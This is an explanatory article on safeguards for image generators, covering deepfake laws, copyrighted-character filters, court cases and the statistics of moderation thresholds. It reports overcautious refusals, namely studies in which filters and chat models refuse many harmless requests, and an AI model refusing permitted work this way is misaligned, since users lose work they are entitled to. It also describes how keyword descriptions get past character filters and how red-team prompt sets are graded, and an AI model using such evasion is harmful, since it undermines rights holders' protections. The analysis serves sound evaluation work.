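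X is such a platform, and the same group of companies runs the generator. The duty to remove pictures still helps victims only after they find the picture and complain. According to Jaruszewski, one woman whose childhood photograph Grok users had sexualised said X took 12 hours to remove the result. That is well within the new limit, but many people can copy a picture in that time.

With no federal rule on how to build generators, Virginia and Oregon both rely on consumer-protection law, but their cases differ, according to Popular AI. Virginia alleges that the companies misled consumers about their safeguards and concealed risks, and it can seek up to $2,500 for each wilful violation. Oregon, where the maximum is $25,000, also argues that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful practice. If the court accepts this, a company could break Oregon law by releasing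 a poorly protected generator, even if it made no promises about safety.

The European Union regulates the generator directly through its ban on AI systems that make intimate deepfakes. The ban also covers general-purpose systems that reproducibly make such pictures, so a regulator could gather evidence much as Reuters did, by repeating plain requests and counting the results. Other European laws apply to the same companies in other roles. Privacy International describes a Commission investigation of X as a platform under the Digital Services Act, and an Irish inquiry into X's use of personal data.

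Many of the pictures in the CCDH's estimate would fall outside the European ban, which covers only pictures that show intimate parts or sexual activity. The Take It Down Act usually wouldn't cover an ordinary bikini picture of an adult either. (Stricter laws apply to sexualised pictures of children.) A company that blocks only what these two laws forbid would still allow much of what caused the outcry in January.

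In England and Wales, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create a fake intimate picture of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The offence, in force since February 2026, applies to the user even if nobody publishes the picture. In January 2026, ministers also promised to ban the supply of tools that undress people in photographs. As they described it then, the ban would cover only tools with no other purpose, so it would probably not have covered a general image generator such as Grok. The European rule also covers tools with other uses if they reliably undress people and their providers have done too little to prevent this.

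## Recognising copyrighted characters

It is easier for a company to list copyrighted characters than private people, because it can find out who owns each character and collect official drawings. Generators also reliably draw many characters when prompted with their names, as Franchi and colleagues found with Pikachu and Darth Vader. But a user can get the same picture without typing the name, by describing the character or asking for something vaguely similar.

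### Characters without their names

A generator learns which pictures tend to go with which words in its training captions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 captions contain both "videogame" and "plumber", and that 9,000 of their pictures show Nintendo's Mario. A generator that reproduced this pattern exactly would draw Mario for nine in ten prompts with those two words, including prompts from people who wanted a different plumber. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Mario.

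The researchers tested 50 characters from 18 studios and subsidiaries, including Batman, Elsa and SpongeBob. To find words that lead a generator to draw each character, they had GPT-4 suggest candidates, then counted how many captions in the LAION collection contained both the word and the character's name. The table shows how many of the 50 characters the open-weight generator Playground v2.5 drew, on average over repeated runs.

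| Prompt | Characters drawn, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| The character's name | 30 |
| Five keywords that often occur with the name in LAION | 20 |
| A description without the name | 21 |
| 50 keywords without the name | 30 |

Leaving out a character's name made no difference when the prompt had enough keywords, but misspelling the name greatly reduced the number of characters drawn. When He and colleagues changed one letter of each name, the generator drew only 8 of the 50 characters, and when they changed three letters, it drew one. A word list that misses misspelled names may therefore let through fewer copies than expected, at least with generators of that period. Newer generators that use a language model as text encoder may well recognise the intended name.

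OpenAI's DALL·E 3 refused prompts that named a character, but it still drew some of the characters from 60-word descriptions.

He and colleagues asked GPT-4V, a model that reads both text and images, whether a picture showed any copyrighted character and, if so, which one. On 200 pictures, it agreed with the majority of six human judges 82.5% of the time. Accuracy fell to 69% when the question named the expected character, so an operator who uses such a model as an output filter should first test a question that names no character.

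### Rewriting the prompt and steering away from the character

*Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (2025) points out that a generator that returned random noise would never copy a character but would be useless. For this reason, He and colleagues measured both how many characters still appeared under each protection and whether the picture still matched the general request, such as "cartoon mouse" for Mickey Mouse. A second model scored the match from 0 to 1, with good matches typically scoring near 0.75 and poor ones near 0.33.

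The first protection was prompt rewriting. GPT-4 turned each name into a description of a different character, following instructions modelled on those of DALL·E. The second was a negative prompt, a text that tells the generator what to avoid. At each noise-removal step the network makes two predictions of the noise, one for each text, and the program combines them:

$$\hat{n} = \hat{n}(x_t, e_-, t) + g\,\big[\hat{n}(x_t, e_+, t) - \hat{n}(x_t, e_-, t)\big]$$

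Here $e_+$ is the embedding of the prompt, $e_-$ is the embedding of the negative prompt, and $g$ is the strength of the steering. With $g = 3$, the setting for Playground v2.5, the result is three times the prompt's prediction minus twice the negative prompt's. This pushes the picture towards the prompt and away from the negative prompt. Many generators already make a second prediction with an empty text, so the method adds almost no computation. Some fast generators skip the second prediction and cannot use the method in this form.

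| Protection | Characters drawn, out of 50 | Match with the general request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 0.75 |
| Negative prompt with the name and ten keywords | 20.7 | 0.72 |
| Rewriting | 14.3 | 0.80 |
| Rewriting, negative prompt "copyrighted character" | 17.3 | 0.80 |
| Rewriting, negative prompt with the name | 7.7 | 0.81 |
| Rewriting, negative prompt with the name and ten keywords | 4.3 | 0.81 |

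Prompt rewriting alone failed for almost half of the characters the generator could draw. One rewrite of "Mario" specified a man of Italian descent with a bushy moustache, a red cap, a red shirt and blue overalls, which describes Mario well. Failed rewrites also contained more of the words that occur with the character's name in LAION than successful ones did. The generic phrase "copyrighted character" did not help, probably because few captions contain it.

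The strongest combination also worked on three other image generators, where between 1.7 and 4.7 characters out of 50 still appeared. On a video generator, 11 did. However, the system has to know which character to avoid. He and colleagues supplied the right name in these experiments, then tested separately whether software could detect a character in the prompt. A language model caught 94% of 200 descriptions of characters and wrongly flagged about 3% of 200 ordinary prompts. A search for similar stored descriptions, much like a concept bank, caught 91% and wrongly flagged 4%. The ordinary prompts were ones unlikely to raise copyright issues, so these results are weak evidence of how either method would handle requests such as "a blue hedgehog in a garden".

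*Erase but Preserve* (2026) instead removes animation characters from the model itself and tries to keep the rest of the scene intact. Its test set covers 80 animation concepts.

### Newer generators

In March 2026, Hoag, Modas and colleagues ran a larger test with 1,809 prompts for 201 characters, celebrities and logos (*Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, 2026). The researchers work for Sony, which owns many films, games and characters. A vision-language model judged the pictures. The table gives results for 8 of the 14 generators.

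| Generator | Requests refused | Recognisable character, celebrity or logo drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Titan Image G2 | 50% | 17% |
| Amazon Nova Canvas | 37% | 14% |
| Runway Gen-4 Image | 31% | 19% |
| OpenAI GPT Image 1 | 16% | 40% |
| OpenAI DALL·E 3 | 11% | 18% |
| Google Imagen 4 | 5% | 49% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 1% | 41% |
| FLUX.1-dev, run locally | 0% | 34% |

Averaged over all 14 generators, about 50% of the prompts with a name produced a recognisable result, compared with 27% to 28% of those without one. The Amazon and Runway systems refused about 80% of the prompts with names. Most of the others were for logos, which these systems hardly ever refused.

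Descriptions were harder to block. Titan refused 66% of the longer descriptions of superheroes and villains, more than any other system, but 17% of these descriptions still produced a recognisable character, which is half of the pictures it released for them. OpenAI's GPT Image 1 refused more requests than the older DALL·E 3 but produced recognisable results more than twice as often. This may be because DALL·E 3 rewrites prompts. OpenAI has since released later models, so these figures do not describe its current service.

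On a separate set of labelled pictures, the judge had an accuracy of 68% and an F1 of 0.71, which together imply that it flagged about 48% of the pictures labelled as negative. Some of those flags may have been right, because each label recorded only whether a picture showed one particular character, person or brand, while the judge checked for any. It found a celebrity in only about 8% of the pictures generated from descriptions that didn't name the celebrity, so it was not flagging people at random. Comparisons between generators are more reliable than the percentages. The test contained no harmless prompts, so it can't measure the false-positive rate of any company's filter.

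### Prompt-Character Divergence

If a picture resembles Mario, either the user described him or the generator supplied him. The difference matters to an operator, because a user who only wanted a plumber would probably be happy with another attempt, while a refusal would puzzle them. Wang and Haverals, in *Prompt-Character Divergence*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, propose a score for how far a picture resembles a character beyond what the prompt would predict:

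$$\text{PC-D}(x, p, c) = \cos\big(f_I(x),\, f_T(c)\big) - \cos\big(f_I(x),\, f_T(p)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $p$ the prompt and $c$ the character's name. $f_I$ and $f_T$ are the image and text encoders of an open version of CLIP. The first term measures how close the picture is to the name, and the second how close it is to the prompt. A second score, name proximity, is $\cos(f_T(p), f_T(c))$ and measures how close the prompt is to the character's name.

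The next table works through the prompt "a cheerful plumber in a video game", with invented similarities and a threshold of −0.10.

| Picture | Similarity to "Mario" | Similarity to the prompt | PC-D | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A close copy of Mario | 0.26 | 0.33 | −0.07 | Yes |
| A plumber who looks nothing like him | 0.17 | 0.34 | −0.17 | No |
| A muddle of pipes | 0.12 | 0.17 | −0.05 | Yes |

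The scores are negative because a prompt usually matches its picture better than a bare name does, and most of the scores in the study were negative too. The third row shows a weakness of the formula, which gives a high score to a picture that matches its prompt badly, even if the picture looks nothing like the character. If the whole prompt is "Mario", the two terms are equal and the score is zero for any picture.

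To validate the score, Wang and Haverals generated 600 pictures with three open generators, using 20 prompts for each of ten characters. Three people, who did not see the prompts or scores, voted on whether each picture resembled the character. The correlation between score and vote was 0.65 for Playground v2.5, 0.54 for SDXL and 0.51 for DeepFloyd IF, though elsewhere the paper gives a range of 0.60 to 0.68. GPT-4.1-mini, a general model that judged the resemblance directly, had a correlation with the votes of 0.61 to 0.89, depending on how the researchers asked.

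The published results for DeepFloyd IF allow a rough test of PC-D as a filter. Of the 100 pictures with scores above the median, 77 resembled the character, compared with 20 of the 100 below it. Blocking everything above the median would have given a recall of 79% and a false-positive rate of 22%. Wang and Haverals offer the score as a way for artists to examine their own pictures, not as a filter, and say that it does not settle questions of copyright or intent.

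A single threshold would work poorly for some characters. The best thresholds for Spider-Man lay between −0.16 and −0.13, and those for Pikachu between −0.06 and −0.04. A prompt's proximity to a character's name is also an unreliable measure of what the user wanted. A full sentence describing Mario's cap, moustache and overalls scored only 0.06, while the keywords "dark, batmobile, black, Batarang, night" scored 0.64 for Batman.

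### When resemblance is copying

Copyright protects the expression of a character, not the idea. Anyone may draw a video-game plumber, but Mario's cap, moustache, overalls and face together make up a protected design. Courts in many countries ask whether a new picture is substantially similar to that design. The tests above measure whether a character is recognisable, which is a useful warning sign, but they can flag pictures that do not infringe and miss some that do.

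Some of the false alarms come from generic character types. Wang and Haverals found high scores for pictures that showed only a typical superhero pose, with no specific likeness. CLIP similarity can fail to distinguish different characters, such as Mario and his brother Luigi. A score for the whole image can also miss a picture that copies only part of a protected work. *AMCR* (2025) proposes a separate check for partial copying.

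Whether a character is protected also depends on its age and on the country. The American copyright in the first Mickey Mouse films expired at the end of 2023. He et al. noted that the white gloves were still protected, but Mickey already wore gloves in cartoons of 1929, which came out of copyright a year later. His later designs remain protected. A similarity score matches all these versions to Mickey, so the operator has to decide which features to block in which year. The original Winnie-the-Pooh drawings are free to use in the United States but still under copyright in Britain.

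Parody is harder still, because it works only if people recognise its target, so a more effective parody may get a higher similarity score. American law can treat parody as fair use, and European law allows exceptions for caricature, parody and pastiche. A toy company with a licence to draw Pikachu would also trigger the same filter as someone selling counterfeit shirts. To handle parody and licensed use, the operator needs information that isn't in the image, such as a customer's licence, or a person who can review an appeal.

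### What Chinese courts require of a filter

In February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court found that a website that drew the Japanese superhero Ultraman on request had infringed the rights to copy and adapt the character. The website, which rented its generator from another company, had started to block certain keywords by the time of the trial, but other words related to Ultraman still produced pictures substantially similar to the originals, according to KWM's *China's First Case on AIGC Output Infringement*.

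According to HFG's *Ultraman defeats AI generated copies*, the court's remedy was that users should still be able to type words related to Ultraman, but the resulting pictures must not be substantially similar to the protected works. A word list cannot meet that standard, because it blocks words the court allows and does not check the pictures. The operator would need to steer generation away from the character or check the output. The court awarded 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) of the 300,000 claimed. It refused to order the deletion of training data because the website had not trained the model. A business that rents a generator is therefore responsible for the generator's output even though the business cannot retrain the model.

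The ruling does not specify how often a filter may fail. The NYS Science & Technology Law Center identifies the hard part of such remedies as deciding how much filtering a court can require and what triggers the duty to filter. The Guangzhou court warned against overburdening providers.

Later rulings dealt with sites where users train small add-on models, called LoRAs, on their own pictures. The lawyers 蔡 and 邱 (2026) compare two of them in *给AI模型训练商的中国法合规清单*. In 2024, Hangzhou courts held a platform liable for helping users train and share an Ultraman model, and ordered it to pay 30,000 yuan. In April 2026, a Shanghai appeal court cleared a platform in a case about Medusa, a character from the Chinese series *Battle Through the Heavens*. It found that the user who trained and sold the models had infringed copyright, but that the platform had reviewed models before publication, offered a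 way to report them, and acted once notified. The court also reasoned that the infringement was not obvious, because judging the similarity took some skill.

In September 2026 China's Supreme People's Court moved further towards this approach, issuing guidance that lets a provider avoid paying compensation if it promptly deletes infringing content after a notice, according to Yicai Global's *China's Supreme People's Court Issues First Rules for AI Adjudication* (2026). A court official argued that providers cannot foresee what users will type or review every result individually. The argument has some force, because although software can check every picture, it cannot reliably decide which resemblances are unlawful. Rights holders can answer that deleting one picture of Ultraman does not prevent the next. Under certain conditions, the guidance also calls for providers to take "necessary measures",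 which could include adding the character to a filter.

### Disney and Universal against Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued the image service Midjourney in California in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed in September. The studios object to Midjourney training on their films and to the pictures it gives users. They argue in their complaint that Midjourney already blocks violence and nudity, so it could also block Darth Vader but chose not to.

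Comparing character filters with nudity filters is only partly fair, because a character filter needs an up-to-date list of characters and drawings for every owner. But Hoag and colleagues found that the Amazon and Runway systems refuse most requests that name a character, so doing this is practical. Every company they tested still has trouble with prompts that describe a character without naming it.

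Midjourney answers that training on the films was fair use and that its terms already forbid users to infringe. It also argues that people have lawful reasons to draw famous characters, including non-commercial fan art, social commentary and trying out ideas. A filter that blocked every recognisable character would also block these uses.

In 2026 Midjourney asked the court to narrow the studios' copyright case, relying on a Supreme Court decision from March that limited internet providers' liability for their customers' infringement. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that the studios replied that the decision still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement. If the law treats the user as the one who makes the copy, the operator's liability may depend on how it advertised the service. If the law treats the operator as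 the copier, weak filters are a more direct legal risk.

The parties are still exchanging evidence. A magistrate judge ordered the studios to hand over some information about their own use of AI but rejected Midjourney's broader requests, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. On 29 September 2026 the judge approved an agreed procedure under which Midjourney must copy the pictures and videos it used to train versions 4 to 8 into storage controlled by the studios' lawyers (PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026)). Those files could show how many pictures of each character Midjourney trained on, and with which captions.

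### Sora 2 and licensing

When OpenAI released the video model Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, it required consent only for depicting real people. Users could generate copyrighted characters unless the owners objected. Within days, they had filled the app with videos of SpongeBob, Pikachu and other famous characters. On 3 October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised owners more detailed control, closer to the opt-in rule for real people, and warned that some unwanted videos would still get through.

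The Motion Picture Association, which represents the large American studios, said that preventing infringement was OpenAI's job, not the owners'. An opt-out rule requires every owner to know about every generator and to list every character, which is hardest for small studios and individual artists. Developers can counter that no complete register of characters exists, so a company that needed permission for each one could not tell which drawings required it. Altman also said that many owners were interested in what he called interactive fan fiction, provided they could set the terms.

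In December 2025, Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI for three years and to invest $1 billion in the company. The agreement did not cover actors' faces or voices. A filter for such a service has to allow Iron Man in his helmet, block the face of the actor who played him, and enforce the owner's limits on what the characters may do. This requires a record of permissions for each character instead of a list of forbidden names, and a face check on the finished picture.

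Licensing pays the owner and gives users the character they asked for, but it covers only owners who sign, and the permission can end. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora, and Disney's planned investment did not go ahead. An operator that allows licensed characters through its filter has to be able to block them again, including when a prompt describes a character without naming it.

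## Setting thresholds and counting wrongful refusals

The right threshold for a filter that detects nudity, faces or cartoon characters depends on how common harmful pictures are and how bad a missed one is compared with a wrongful refusal.

### What a low base rate does

In the comparison by Giakoumoglou and colleagues, Amazon Rekognition had a recall of 70.7% for sexual content and a false-positive rate of 5.4%. OpenAI's moderation service had a recall of 30.4% and a false-positive rate of 0.08%.

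With $N$ pictures, a base rate $\pi$, recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$,

$$\text{caught} = N\pi r, \qquad \text{wrongly blocked} = N(1-\pi)f, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)f}$$

The table applies this to a million pictures, assuming that one in 1,000 is harmful.

| | Rekognition | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful pictures caught | 707 | 304 |
| Harmful pictures missed | 293 | 696 |
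| Harmless pictures wrongly blocked | about 53,900 | about 760 |
| Precision | 1.3% | 29% |

In the study itself, where about 12% of the pictures were sexual, precision was 64.7% for Rekognition and 98.2% for OpenAI's service.

OpenAI's false-positive rate is based on one error in 1,316 pictures. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.002% to 0.42%, or 20 to 4,200 wrongful blocks per million. Rekognition's interval runs from 42,000 to 68,000 per million, so the difference between the two services is real, though its exact size is uncertain.

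Both rates may overstate wrongful flags in ordinary traffic, because most of the pictures without sexual content came from prompts for gore, hate or other harms. The researchers also ran OpenAI's service on their full set of pictures. Of the pictures made from ordinary news captions, it flagged 0.2% of AbsoluteReality's as sexual and 0.0%, after rounding, of those from each of the other four generators. The average is about 0.04%, and some of those flags may have been correct. The researchers don't give Rekognition's equivalent for sexual content. For violence, Rekognition flagged between 1.4% and 2.3% of the ordinary pictures, depending on the generator, while people found violence in only 0.4% of the sample they checked.

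People now create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). At that volume, a false-positive rate of 5.4% would mean about 216 million wrongful refusals a week, and a rate of 0.08% would mean about 3 million.

### What each error costs

If a missed harmful picture costs $C_m$ and a wrongful refusal costs $C_w$, the total cost of a filter is

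$$N\left[\,C_m\,\pi(1-r) + C_w\,(1-\pi)f\,\right]$$

Nobody can measure exactly how bad either error is, but choosing between two filters only requires judging how many wrongful refusals are as bad as releasing one harmful picture. In the example above, switching from OpenAI's service to Rekognition would catch 403 more harmful pictures and wrongly block about 53,100 more harmless ones, or about 132 wrongful refusals for each extra catch. An operator who thinks releasing a harmful picture is as bad as 50 wrongful refusals should prefer OpenAI's service, while one who thinks it is as bad as 500 should prefer Rekognition.

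The exchange rate gets worse as harmful pictures become rarer.

| Share of harmful pictures | Wrongful refusals per picture caught, OpenAI instead of no filter | Wrongful refusals per extra picture caught, Rekognition instead of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.25 | 13 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.5 | 132 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 25 | 1,320 |

At one in 10,000, even the operator who tolerates 500 wrongful refusals per catch should keep OpenAI's service. OpenAI's service with a lower threshold might beat both options.

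The ratio should differ between harms. A fake nude can damage a classmate's life, while an unlicensed drawing of Elsa costs Disney little, so a company has good reason to accept more wrongful refusals from its nudity filter than from its character filter. A miss hurts the person in the picture, who is usually not a customer, while a wrongful refusal may lead a user to cancel a subscription. A company that considered only its own revenue would therefore set its thresholds too high, unless lawsuits or regulators made misses expensive.

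Companies change how they weigh the two. When OpenAI launched image generation in GPT-4o in March 2025, its head of model behaviour described a move from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a more precise approach aimed at preventing real-world harm (*Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*). In the formula, this change corresponds to a higher $C_w$.

### Turning a score into a probability

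Suppose a filter could tell the operator the probability $p$ that a picture is harmful. Allowing the picture has an expected cost of $pC_m$, and blocking it has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_w$. The operator should block it when the first is larger, which means when

$$p > \frac{C_w}{C_w + C_m}$$

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the threshold should be 1/101, or about 1%. The default of 0.5 is right only when the two errors are equally bad.

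This rule needs calibrated scores. A filter is calibrated if 20% of the pictures it scores at 0.2 are harmful, and likewise for every other score. Many filters rank pictures well without being calibrated. OpenAI's service may be one of them, since 56 of the 57 pictures it scored above 0.5 were sexual. If its scores were calibrated, almost half of the pictures scored just above 0.5 would be harmless, so either nearly all 57 scored close to 1 or the scores were too low.

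To calibrate a filter, the operator labels a sample of pictures, groups them by score, and records the share of harmful ones in each group. A random sample is inefficient because, if one picture in 1,000 is harmful, 10,000 random pictures would contain only about ten harmful ones. The operator can instead label one in ten of the pictures that score above 0.1 and one in 1,000 of the rest, then count each labelled picture from the first group ten times and each from the second 1,000 times to restore the true proportions.

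Calibration on a test set doesn't carry over to live traffic with a different base rate. If harmful and harmless pictures get the same scores in both places, the operator can correct the odds:

$$\frac{p_{\text{live}}}{1-p_{\text{live}}} = \frac{p_{\text{test}}}{1-p_{\text{test}}} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{live}}/(1-\pi_{\text{live}})}{\pi_{\text{test}}/(1-\pi_{\text{test}})}$$

In the moderation study's sample, the odds of sexual content were 184 to 1,316. A picture with a calibrated probability of 50% on that sample has a probability of 0.7% on traffic with odds of 1 to 999. An operator who considers a miss 100 times as bad as a wrongful refusal should allow this picture, and one who considers it 500 times as bad should block it. This adjustment for different odds fails if the company changes its generator, because the new generator's harmful pictures may score lower than the old one's.

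### Sending doubtful cases to a second check

A filter with one threshold has to either block or allow every picture. With two thresholds, it can block pictures that score above the higher one, allow those that score below the lower one, and pass the rest to a slower model or a person.

In an invented example, a million pictures include 1,000 harmful ones. The filter blocks 400 harmful and 500 harmless pictures, and marks 500 harmful and 20,000 harmless ones as doubtful. It allows the rest, including 100 harmful ones. A second model flags 90% of the doubtful harmful pictures and 5% of the doubtful harmless ones. Human reviewers are right 95% of the time and take 30 seconds per picture.

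| Treatment of doubtful pictures | Harmful pictures blocked | Harmless pictures blocked | Reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow them all | 400 | 500 | none |
| Block them all | 900 | 20,500 | none |
| People review them all | 875 | 1,500 | 171 hours |
| People review those the second model flags | 828 | 550 | 12 hours |

On a service with 4 billion pictures a week, reviewing every doubtful picture would take about 17,000 people working 40 hours a week. If the second model screened the doubtful pictures first, about 1,200 people would be enough. Most image services could not afford even 1,200 reviewers, and few users would wait for a person to approve a picture. An operator might therefore let the second model decide nearly all doubtful cases and keep its staff for appeals, reports from victims and random checks.

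The last row of the table assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the second model's, but a picture that confuses a model may also confuse a person. People also disagree about some harms much more than others. In the study by Giakoumoglou and colleagues, agreement between annotators was 0.85 on sexual content (where 1 is perfect), 0.61 on hate speech, and 0.46 on how easily someone could mistake a picture for a real photograph. That last judgement matters for deepfakes because both the European ban and the American act depend on realism. Reviewers would need written examples of borderline cases.

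Abstention also depends on identifying the cases the filter is likely to get wrong. Zheng and Seidman (2026), in *Post-hoc Selective Classification for Reliable Synthetic Image Detection*, studied this for detectors that distinguish generated pictures from photographs. When the test pictures differed from the training pictures in common ways, the usual confidence scores were sometimes worse than random at picking out the detectors' mistakes. A system that used those scores to decide which pictures a person should review could therefore miss many of the mistakes.

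Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, published work that combined confidence scores from several layers inside a detector. This reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve by up to 70%. The curve shows how the error rate among the cases a detector decides changes with the share of cases it decides, so a smaller area is better. Filters that look for nudity or violence may not see the same gain, but they can also make mistakes with high confidence. Reviewing a small random sample of confidently allowed pictures would reveal such errors.

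### When several checks can each block

In the review example, a doubtful picture was blocked only if the second model and a person both objected. Image services usually arrange their main checks the other way round, so that a request fails if any one of them objects. If two such checks have recalls $r_1$ and $r_2$ and make independent errors, a harmful picture gets through with probability

$$(1-r_1)(1-r_2)$$

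Two checks that each miss 10% would together miss 1%. Wrongful refusals accumulate at the same time. The combined false-positive rate is

$$f_1 + f_2 - f_{12}$$

where $f_{12}$ is the share of harmless requests that both checks block. When the rates are small and the errors independent, $f_{12}$ is tiny and the rates practically add. Five checks that each wrongly block 1% of requests would together block almost 5%.

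A company can test whether misses are independent by recording what each check would have done on the same pictures. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) includes counts of this kind. OpenAI gave its generator prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, and an automated grader judged each result ten times to pick out those that broke the rules. The company then counted how many of these pictures a prompt check and an image check would have stopped.

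| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 | 464 |
| Missed by the image check | 87 (12.7%) | 107 (23.1%) |
| Missed by the prompt check | 156 (22.8%) | 242 (52.2%) |
| Missed by both, if errors were independent | 20 (2.9%) | 56 (12.0%) |
| Missed by both, as counted | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

The two checks' mistakes were close to independent. In standard mode, both checks missed the same picture about a third more often than they would have if their mistakes were independent, and in thinking mode hardly more often. This is plausible because one check analyzes text and the other analyzes an image. Two image classifiers trained on similar data would probably share far more of their mistakes, so a company gains more from adding a check that uses different evidence than from adding another of the same kind.

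True recall may be lower than these counts suggest. The grader is itself a model, and the table would not include a forbidden picture that the grader and both checks missed.

### Reading OpenAI's published rates

OpenAI summarises these results as "safe output", the share of all generated pictures that either obeyed the rules or would have been caught. It was 99.1% in standard mode and 99.2% in thinking mode. The checks' recall, the share of forbidden pictures they caught, was 96.1% in standard mode but only 87.5% in thinking mode. Safe output was nearly equal because the generator made fewer forbidden pictures in thinking mode, where OpenAI had trained it to turn harmful requests into harmless pictures. Only 6.7% of its pictures broke the rules in that mode, compared with 22% in standard mode. Safe output is a fair measure of the whole system, but judging the filters requires recall.

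Neither figure measures wrongful refusals. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), which covers its March 2025 image generator, describes an automated test that counted both kinds of error. OpenAI built the test from thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to get past the safeguards.

| Safeguards in GPT-4o image generation | No forbidden output | No wrongful refusal |
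|---|---|---|
| Prompt and output blocking | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| The same, plus refusals by the chat model | 97.1% | 85.6% |

Letting the chat model refuse as well reduced the rate of forbidden outputs from 4.5% to 2.9%, but raised the rate of wrongful refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%. The test requests came from attempts to break the rules, so the permitted ones were probably much closer to the limit than ordinary requests, and most users would see far fewer wrongful refusals. Still, an extra check can reduce forbidden outputs modestly while greatly increasing wrongful refusals.

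The system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, published in September 2026, reports safety results but not wrongful refusals. The larger rates on a set of prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures are shown below.

| Model | Safe picture | Blocked | Forbidden picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Images 2.0, tested again for comparison | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |

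OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the 2.5 models and Images 2.0 in the share of forbidden pictures shown, overall or in any category. Some categories were small. The published rates for sexual content, 0.52%, 1.04% and 2.07%, match one, two and four pictures out of 193. With Sunburst, the rate was 1.64% for a mixed category that includes fabricated or compromising pictures of real people, and 0.35% for political content.

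Images 2.0 also did worse in this test than in its own system card, where about 0.9% of its pictures were forbidden but not caught. The prompts probably differed, so rates from different tests should not be compared. Without a count of wrongful refusals, outsiders can't tell whether Sunburst's filters have become more accurate or only stricter since GPT-4o. OpenAI released Images 2.6 in November 2026, so the 2.5 figures already describe the previous version.

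### Harmless requests that sound harmful

Outside researchers can measure wrongful refusals by sending a service harmless prompts and counting how many it refuses. Few everyday prompts would be refused, so the count would reveal little. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses 4,600 harmless prompts that sound harmful, in nine categories that include sexual content, copyright, privacy and violence. One is a request for a tutorial on destroying infrastructure with fireworks in the game *Minecraft*.

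The researchers had a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, rewrite harmless questions that chatbots tend to refuse as requests for pictures. Gemini wrote new prompts for the violence and discrimination categories. It then removed the prompts it judged harmful, and a human check of 100 prompts per category found that more than 92% of those it passed were harmless. The researchers then gave each prompt eight times to another model, Chameleon-7B, and kept those it often refused. Because this selection deliberately makes the set difficult, its refusal rates do not estimate how often ordinary users are refused.

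Gemini also rewrote 1,800 of the harmless prompts as harmful ones, and 1,785 of these remained after checking. The table shows averages over the nine categories. The last column adds cases where a system accepted a harmful prompt but drew a harmless picture, as judged by a majority of three vision-language models.

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Harmful prompts handled safely |
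|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 on the ChatGPT website | 51.7% | 76.3% | 82.5% |
| FLUX 1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% | 62.2% |
| Google Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 57.5% |
| DALL·E 3 for developers | 18.5% | 57.2% | 67.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 with an image checker | 2.0% | 3.0% | 19.5% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that safer systems also tend to refuse more harmless prompts. Across systems and broad groups of categories, the rank correlation between safety and wrongful refusals was 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Ranking the five systems by their averages in the table gives a weaker correlation of 0.70. The developers' version of DALL·E 3 was both safer and less likely to refuse harmless prompts than Imagen 3 or FLUX 1.1 Pro. A better filter can therefore reduce both errors, which a new threshold cannot do.

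The two versions of DALL·E 3 may show the effect of changing a threshold. Cheng and colleagues suspect that both versions used the same filters, with a stricter policy on the website. If so, the stricter policy led to the refusal of 19 percentage points more of the harmful prompts and 33 points more of the harmless ones. FLUX 1.1 Pro's position partly reflects the researchers' choice to set its tolerance for unsafe content to the lowest level.

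The averages hide large differences between subjects. Each cell gives the share of harmless prompts refused, then the share of harmful ones.

| Subject | Imagen 3 | DALL·E 3, developers | DALL·E 3, website | FLUX 1.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 68% / 100% | 34% / 99% | 37% / 100% | 62% / 100% |
| Private information about individuals | 36% / 59% | 8% / 55% | 88% / 93% | 15% / 10% |
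| Copyright | 10% / 15% | 6% / 35% | 47% / 72% | 3% / 12% |
| Illegal activities | 48% / 59% | 43% / 49% | 74% / 67% | 73% / 58% |

All four systems refused almost every harmful sexual prompt, but they also refused between a third and two thirds of the harmless ones. On privacy, the DALL·E website blocked harmful prompts by refusing almost all prompts, including harmless ones. On illegal activities, the website and FLUX refused more of the harmless prompts than of the harmful ones. In one pair, the harmless prompt, for a video-game scene about planning heroin smuggling, was refused, while the harmful one, for a realistic scene of people charting smuggling routes on a map, was accepted.

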